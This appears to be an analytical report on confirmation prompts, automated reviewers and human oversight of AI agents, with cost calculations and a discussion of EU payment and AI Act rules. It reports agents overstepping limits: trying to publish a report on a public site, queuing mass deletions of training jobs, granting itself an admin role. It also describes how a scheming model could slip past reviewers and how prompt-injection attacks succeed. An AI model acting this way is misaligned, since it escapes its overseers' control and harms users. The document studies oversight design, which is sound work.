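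This is one payments specialist's interpretation of a text that is not yet law. Berryman's *Two EU sites, two clocks* (2026) reports that the Council of the EU adopted its position on October 29, 2026, by 27 votes to 0. Sartor and Orban, in *Payment Services Regulation (PSR) in 2026* (2026), expect companies to have to comply from the first half of 2028. Separately, PYMNTS's *UK’s FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance* (2026) reported in October that the UK's financial regulator plans a framework covering how people delegate authority to agents and who is accountable for the results.

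Authentication rules could keep a human step in many purchases even after agents become very good at resisting injection, because the rules apply regardless of how often attacks succeed. But they mainly protect against payments by someone other than the account holder. Like the Face ID check for OpenAI's dots, they don't ensure that the user has read the order.

The EU's new rules would also require payment providers to offer spending limits, according to the European Parliament's *Payment services deal*. If the bank enforces a limit that the agent can't change, that limit caps the loss even when the user approves a bad purchase.

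## What the cases share, and what is lost when confirmations go

The designs described so far differ in who decides, what the decision is based on, how often a person has to answer, and what evidence supports each design.

| Design | Who decides | Basis for the decision | How often a person answers | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator and ChatGPT agent | User | A question the model writes | Before each risky step | Tests of whether the agent asks |
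| Claude Code, manual approval | User | Usually the raw command | Often dozens of times a day | Anthropic's experiment, which counts against it |
| Allow rules | User, once | The start of a command | Never again for matching commands | None |
| Auto mode and Auto-review | A separate model | The user's messages and the agent's actions | Mostly after the reviewer blocks something | Catch rates on test cases |
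| Prudentia | Data labels, then the user | A document or an action | When untrusted data could have influenced an action | Simulated tasks without human users |
| AP2 mandates | User, in advance | Limits on the purchase | Once per mandate | No user tests |

Developers have tested the agents far more thoroughly than they have tested people's ability to check them. OpenAI measured how often Operator asked for confirmation, but not how well users answered. Kolluri and colleagues assumed that users would answer correctly. Among these developers, only Anthropic published a large test of how often people catch problems, when it made auto mode the default.

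The agents that asked for confirmation most often were also the first to stop asking. *ChatGPT Operator system prompt* (Willison, 2025) quotes Operator's instructions, which security researcher Johann Rehberger obtained. They told the agent to ask before "the final step of any task with external side effects" but not before adding items to a cart, so a shopping trip usually led to one prompt. Claude Code originally asked by default before every file write and shell command. By late 2026, OpenAI's agents still asked before paying, while Claude Code ran most commands without asking.

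### What one prompt prevents

A prompt stops an attack only if three things happen. The attack has to sway the agent (with probability *s*), the harmful action has to trigger a prompt (*c*), and the user has to reject it (*d*). For each attack, the prompt therefore prevents an average of

*s* × *c* × *d*

successful attacks. The table compares an agent as vulnerable as Operator with one as robust as the Claude models that Trajectory Labs tested, keeping *c* and *d* the same.

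| | Vulnerable agent | Robust agent |
|---|---|---|
| *s*, attack sways the agent | 0.23 | 0.0009 |
| *c*, action triggers a prompt | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| *d*, user rejects it | 0.136 | 0.136 |
| Attacks the prompt prevents | 2.9 in 100 | 1.1 in 10,000 |

The prompt prevents about 256 times less harm with the robust agent, but the user gets just as many prompts.

These inputs come from different tests and only illustrate the mechanism. The 23% is Operator's failure rate on 31 known browser attacks, while the 0.09% comes from newer models facing different attacks. OpenAI measured the 92% on ordinary tasks, and the 13.6% comes from testers reading shell commands. The calculation also assumes that *c* and *d* stay fixed. A hijacked agent might skip the prompt, which would lower *c*. If users see fewer harmful requests as agents improve, they may pay less attention, which would lower *d* and make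 the benefit fall faster than *s*.

Suppose one task in 1,000 contains an attack, each task leads to one prompt, and each prompt costs 4 cents of the user's time, as in the earlier purchase example. Stopping one attack then costs about $1,400 of the user's time with the vulnerable agent and about $355,000 with the robust one. A developer who thinks a typical attack costs the user $5,000 would keep the prompt for the vulnerable agent and remove it for the robust one.

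### What could reverse the result

Wider access could make the prompt worthwhile again because a successful attack could do more damage. OpenAI has warned that an attack on a browser agent could do nearly anything its user can do in the browser, such as sending money or deleting files in the cloud. An agent that can change a company's production database or release its source code could easily cause more than $355,000 of damage. By the same calculation, a prompt that isn't worthwhile for routine email can be worthwhile for a few very costly actions.

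Giving agents more tasks doesn't have the same effect. If a user delegates ten times as many tasks and the share containing attacks stays the same, both the attacks and the prompts increase tenfold, so each prompt is as useful as before. More use would matter if it attracted more attackers, because a larger share of tasks would then contain an attack.

*s* also depends heavily on the attacker. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported in December 2025 that targeted attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded more than 30% of the time. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) describes low failure rates when attacks arrived directly in the chat but higher rates when they came through tools and outside content. With *s* at 0.3, a prompt would prevent about 3.8 attacks in 100, more than it did with the vulnerable agent in the table.

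An attacker can also keep trying. With 1,000 independent attempts, each with a 0.09% chance of success, an attacker has a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. Confirmation prompts would lower this only to 55% if users answered them as badly as Anthropic's testers did. Persistent attackers are therefore a good reason to distrust a low average for *s*, but they do little to justify relying on inattentive users instead.

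People might reject more harmful requests if prompts were rare, but that alone can't make up for a 256-fold fall in *s*. Participants in Yan's experiment blocked about 60% of unrequested actions, and at that rate the prompt would stop about five attacks in 10,000 with the robust agent. Even a perfect reviewer would stop only about eight, far fewer than the 290 that careless users stop with the vulnerable agent.

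Asking less often could, in theory, make each prompt prevent more harm. Suppose software chose one request in 240 to show the user, its selection included every harmful one, and users rejected 60% of the harmful ones. Each prompt would then prevent about four times as much harm as it did with the vulnerable agent. But software this good at finding harmful requests could block them itself. A person adds protection only for actions that the software would otherwise have allowed. In auto mode, prompts mostly return after the reviewer has blocked something, so a careless approval can undo a correct block.

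### Whether robustness caused the removals

The calculation explains why a developer might remove prompts from a robust agent, but not why developers did. In October 2025, Anthropic introduced sandboxing to reduce prompts, two months before The Decoder reported the high success rate against Opus 4.5. When Anthropic announced auto mode in March 2026, it said that frequent prompts kept users from starting a large task and walking away. Trębacz and colleagues also cited frustration and fatigue in arguing for Auto-review.

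Fatigue and lost time were therefore enough for developers to start removing prompts. Users had already turned off many prompts themselves for the same reasons, and a quarter of Claude Code's interactive sessions began in bypass mode. Keeping every prompt would mainly have affected the people who hadn't turned them off.

As models improved, each interruption also held up more work. Anthropic describes research agents at Nuro that work overnight and have finished code changes ready for review by morning. If such an agent asks for permission at 11 p.m. and nobody answers until 8 a.m., it loses nine hours of working time. According to The Decoder, Anthropic sees a "deployment overhang", meaning that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. These delays would have given developers a reason to remove prompts even if resistance to injection had never improved.

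Robustness seems to have mattered more for how far the removal of confirmations went. In July 2026, Cat Wu of Anthropic told Willison that the company had "pretty much mitigated every attack" and that the risks from injection were far lower with auto mode than with the average human reviewer. This argument depends partly on how poorly people review requests. An automated reviewer that misses 11% of dangerous commands compares well with people who miss 86%, but it would be hard to defend as a replacement for people who miss 5%.

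Whether OpenAI replaced prompts with a more robust system also depends on what counts as robustness. It did if the term includes safeguards such as Auto-review, but if the term means only the model's own resistance to prompt injection, OpenAI removed prompts before achieving robustness.

Greater robustness to prompt injection doesn't always lead developers to remove confirmations, either. OpenAI's agents still ask before payments, and Anthropic doesn't let Claude make purchases or create accounts in Chrome at all. Developers have been most likely to keep confirmations where they are infrequent and the action has serious consequences. This pattern fits the calculation, but fatigue alone could also explain it.

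Trębacz and colleagues expect more confirmations to be removed. They want agents that people can eventually trust with the same permissions as employees, and say in a footnote that this "far future" might arrive as soon as late 2026.

### How involved people were

In OpenAI's snapshot of 10,000 actions, Auto-review reduced the number of decisions put to a person from 720 to three. How much human involvement this removed depends on how much thought people gave those 720 approvals.

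An approval is a real check only if the person would have rejected a harmful request. If Codex users were as attentive as Anthropic's testers, about 98 of 720 manual approvals would have been real checks. Three is still far fewer than 98, so people lost some control over the agent, but much less than you would think from the number of clicks.

People also use confirmation prompts to direct the work. At Claude Code's 3% rejection rate, users would have rejected about 22 of the 720 requests, usually because they disagreed with the agent's approach. An automated reviewer that checks for danger doesn't replace these decisions, because it will allow a harmless command even if the user would have preferred a simpler solution. Users can still interrupt the agent or object to a plan beforehand.

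### Mistakes and responsibility

Confirmation prompts gave people a chance to catch errors that no attacker caused. In its May 2025 addendum on Operator, OpenAI credited the prompts with removing most of the risk that the agent would accidentally reveal private data, though it manually reviewed only nine scenarios.

Automated reviewers can catch such errors too. Anthropic describes three cases from its own offices in which auto mode stopped Claude when no attack was involved. After failing to upload a report to an internal drive, Claude tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. In another session, it tried to stop processes across about 2,000 pods (groups of running software) and queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs on hundreds of GPUs. In the third, a user wanted read-only access to billing, but Claude chose a role with full administrative control.

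Anthropic selected these cases because the reviewer worked, so they don't show how often it fails. They do show the kind of request a tired person might easily approve. The name of a cloud role, for example, may mean little to someone who only wants to see a bill.

Responsibility is harder to hand over. Commenting on OpenAI's browser agent, Willison says he would let a trusted friend use his logged-in browser only because the friend would face social consequences for abusing that trust. An AI system faces no such consequences. If an agent sends an insulting email, the recipient will blame the person whose name is on it, even if a reviewer approved it.

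Users can consent in advance, for example by telling an agent to accept any meeting request from their manager. This works when they can foresee what the agent will do. A user who asks it to "deal with my inbox" has given much vaguer consent, and may learn what the agent wrote only when someone replies. A confirmation prompt before sending turns that general permission into approval of a specific message, if the user reads it.

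### Misbehaviour without an attacker

An agent might also act against its user's wishes because of a goal it acquired in training. Researchers call it scheming when a model strategically hides such a goal. Trębacz and colleagues state that Auto-review doesn't protect against scheming. A scheming model could make a harmful request look innocent, or do harm inside the sandbox, where the reviewer never sees it. The researchers recommend adding other monitoring, such as checks of the model's written reasoning.

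Confirmation prompts have much the same weaknesses as automated review. Actions inside the sandbox don't trigger a prompt under manual approval either. A request that fools an automated reviewer may also fool a person, especially if the agent writes the explanation of the request.

A person has knowledge that neither the agent nor an automated reviewer has. For example, an agent may ask to pay a supplier when everything in its files supports the payment, but the user may remember cancelling the contract by phone the day before. An automated reviewer made by the same company as the agent might also share some of the agent's flaws, since both could come from similar training, though none of the tests described here measured this.

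According to Trębacz and colleagues, training the main agent to complete tasks also creates pressure to treat an approval boundary as one more obstacle to get around, so they give the approval decision to a separate agent. A user who wants the task finished is under similar pressure to approve.

### How oversight can weaken the overseer

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026), a position paper published in August, makes the strongest case that removing prompts isn't the only problem. It draws on research into automation and human-computer interaction to argue that current agents make people worse at oversight even while the prompts remain.

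In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge observed that the better an automated system works, the less practice its operators get, so they are least prepared when it fails and they have to take over. Mitchell and colleagues argue that agents add to this problem because users have to supervise the agent while pursuing their own goal. Users receive more plans, tool calls and results than they can follow, and most decisions are so routine that users rely on quick judgement. Switching to careful analysis in the middle of a task is difficult.

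Poor oversight could then make the agents worse. Companies often train and evaluate models using people's reactions. If tired users approve confident summaries faster than careful ones, and developers count those approvals as successes, training could favour summaries that discourage scrutiny. Mitchell and colleagues suggest this feedback loop is possible but don't measure it in any agent.

Their remedies divide the work between developers, who design the agent, and deployers, the organisations that use it.

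| Type of remedy | Example |
|---|---|
| Strategic friction | The user records a decision before seeing the agent's recommendation |
| Decision design | The agent completes a unit of work and shows all the changes together |
| Behavioural monitoring | The organisation plants known errors to test whether reviewers notice them |
| Training | Employees regularly do the work without an agent |
| Workload | Reviewers take breaks and rotate between tasks |
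| Role design | The reviewer doesn't benefit from approving the result |

The planted errors, which Mitchell and colleagues call canaries, resemble what Anthropic did to its testers. Used routinely, canaries could also give reviewers something to find. Someone who answers 50 prompts a day might see one daily instead of waiting months for a real attack. This may not be enough to keep them attentive, since the students in the app store experiment grew careless even though more than a third of their warnings listed a forbidden permission. But the students faced no consequences for a mistake, whereas an organisation could respond to a missed canary by telling the reviewer immediately or sending them on a break.

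Monitoring reviewers also has drawbacks. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that an employer could use the data to judge employees' performance, and that people may learn to satisfy the measure without reviewing any better. For example, reviewers may learn to wait before clicking if a company tracks how long they spend on each prompt. Initial evidence also suggests that people may dislike systems designed to make them rely less on AI, so companies that sell agents have little reason to add friction.

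### Three objections

Mitchell and colleagues answer three objections to their view. One is that the harm to people's thinking is modest and will fade as people get used to agents, just as they learned how far to trust search engines. They reply that a search engine only returns results for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions the user has to authorise, and that agents are changing faster than people can adapt.

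Experienced Claude Code users approve more automatically but also interrupt more, which can be used to support either side. Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, calls the change a deliberate shift in strategy, while The Decoder stresses that experienced users don't intervene much more often. Nobody has shown whether the interruptions came at the right moments.

Another objection is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues agree that both are necessary, but argue that explanations can increase misplaced trust and can't fix a bad workload. Hossain and colleagues' experiment supports the objection more strongly, because their consent ledger more than halved approvals of bad requests. But the experiment was too short to show whether people would still read the ledger after a month.

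The last objection is that better alignment will make human oversight unnecessary. Mitchell and colleagues reply that the objection relies on advances nobody has demonstrated, and that training on human preferences can't correct a model if the people giving the feedback have stopped paying attention. OpenAI's results for GPT-6 Astra, published the following month, weaken part of this reply. Astra had fewer unwanted outcomes without a confirmation policy than its predecessor had with one. Alignment has reduced the need for confirmation in ordinary office work but hasn't eliminated it.

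The paper's weakest claim is that the damage lasts. Much of the evidence comes from other kinds of automation, users' own accounts, and studies of AI used for tasks such as essay writing. None of it measures whether the catch rate of people supervising agents falls over months. Anthropic's testers got worse within a session, but tiredness could explain that, and they might have recovered by the next morning.

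### Where freed attention goes

Anthropic takes nearly the opposite view of automated review. It argues that prompts force developers to make dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day, often in the middle of other work, so they are more likely to miss something important. In its view, people can concentrate on the decisions that matter if software handles the routine ones.

Both sides want to treat expert attention as scarce. Mitchell and colleagues recommend setting limits within which an agent can act without approval, and using automated checks for anything that doesn't need human judgement. They would object mainly to removing prompts without doing anything to keep people able to take over.

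It is unknown whether people use the freed attention for important decisions. If auto mode caused the increase in pull requests that Anthropic reports, some of the time saved went into producing more code, which someone then has to review. At Adobe, for instance, an agent builds and checks changes to pricing and promotional pages covering more than 90 countries before engineers receive them. Reviewing a finished change may be a better use of attention than approving hundreds of commands, because the engineer can see the whole result, but it can't stop an email that the agent has already sent.

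Bainbridge's problem also applies to the prompts that remain. When Claude Code returns to manual approval after repeated blocks, the user may have stopped watching the task hours earlier. Someone who had read and approved each command might remember what the agent was doing, but someone who had clicked through without reading wouldn't. A good summary of the agent's recent work might help both the user who stopped watching and the one who clicked through.

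### What Article 14 requires

The EU's AI Act makes human oversight a legal requirement for some systems. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, the consolidated text as of July 2026, developers must design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The measures have to suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. As far as appropriate and proportionate, the people responsible for oversight must be able to

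- understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for problems
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop it safely with a stop button or something similar.

Article 14 doesn't require a person to approve every action. A company could use an automated reviewer and still comply, if its staff can monitor, override and stop the agent. Confirmation prompts alone wouldn't be enough to comply. A recruiter who sees only "Send 40 rejection emails?", for example, can't interpret how the agent ranked the candidates. The rules are stricter for remote biometric identification, where at least two qualified people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

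The requirement to remain aware of automation bias may achieve little by itself. In Wu and colleagues' survey, developers who knew of problems with agents weren't more careful than those who didn't. But Article 14 also requires oversight to be effective, and a regulator could treat a low catch rate as evidence that it isn't.

Most everyday uses of agents fall outside these rules. A system is high-risk if it has one of the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as screening job applicants. It is also high-risk if it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, that needs an independent safety assessment. A tool sold only to sort a person's mail would probably not be high-risk. Someone who uses an agent for personal, non-professional purposes also has no duties as a deployer, under the definition reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*.

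Whether general-purpose agents count as high-risk is less certain. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (May 2026), a system is high-risk if its developer markets it for almost any purpose and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses. Excluding those uses in the terms of service isn't enough if the advertising shows the agent choosing between job applicants. The law firm Arthur Cox explains that the Act requires oversight of high-risk systems, and that having oversight doesn't stop a system from being high-risk, so a developer couldn't escape the rules by adding a confirmation prompt. The guidelines are a draft and won't bind the courts even when final.

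None of these duties applies yet. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives December 2, 2027 as the start date for the uses listed in Annex III and August 2, 2028 for regulated products. In July 2026, the EU postponed the start dates from August 2026 and August 2027. One reason was that the technical standards companies would use to show compliance weren't ready, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated this October). Anthropic began making auto mode the default in most Claude apps more than a year before the December 2027 start date.
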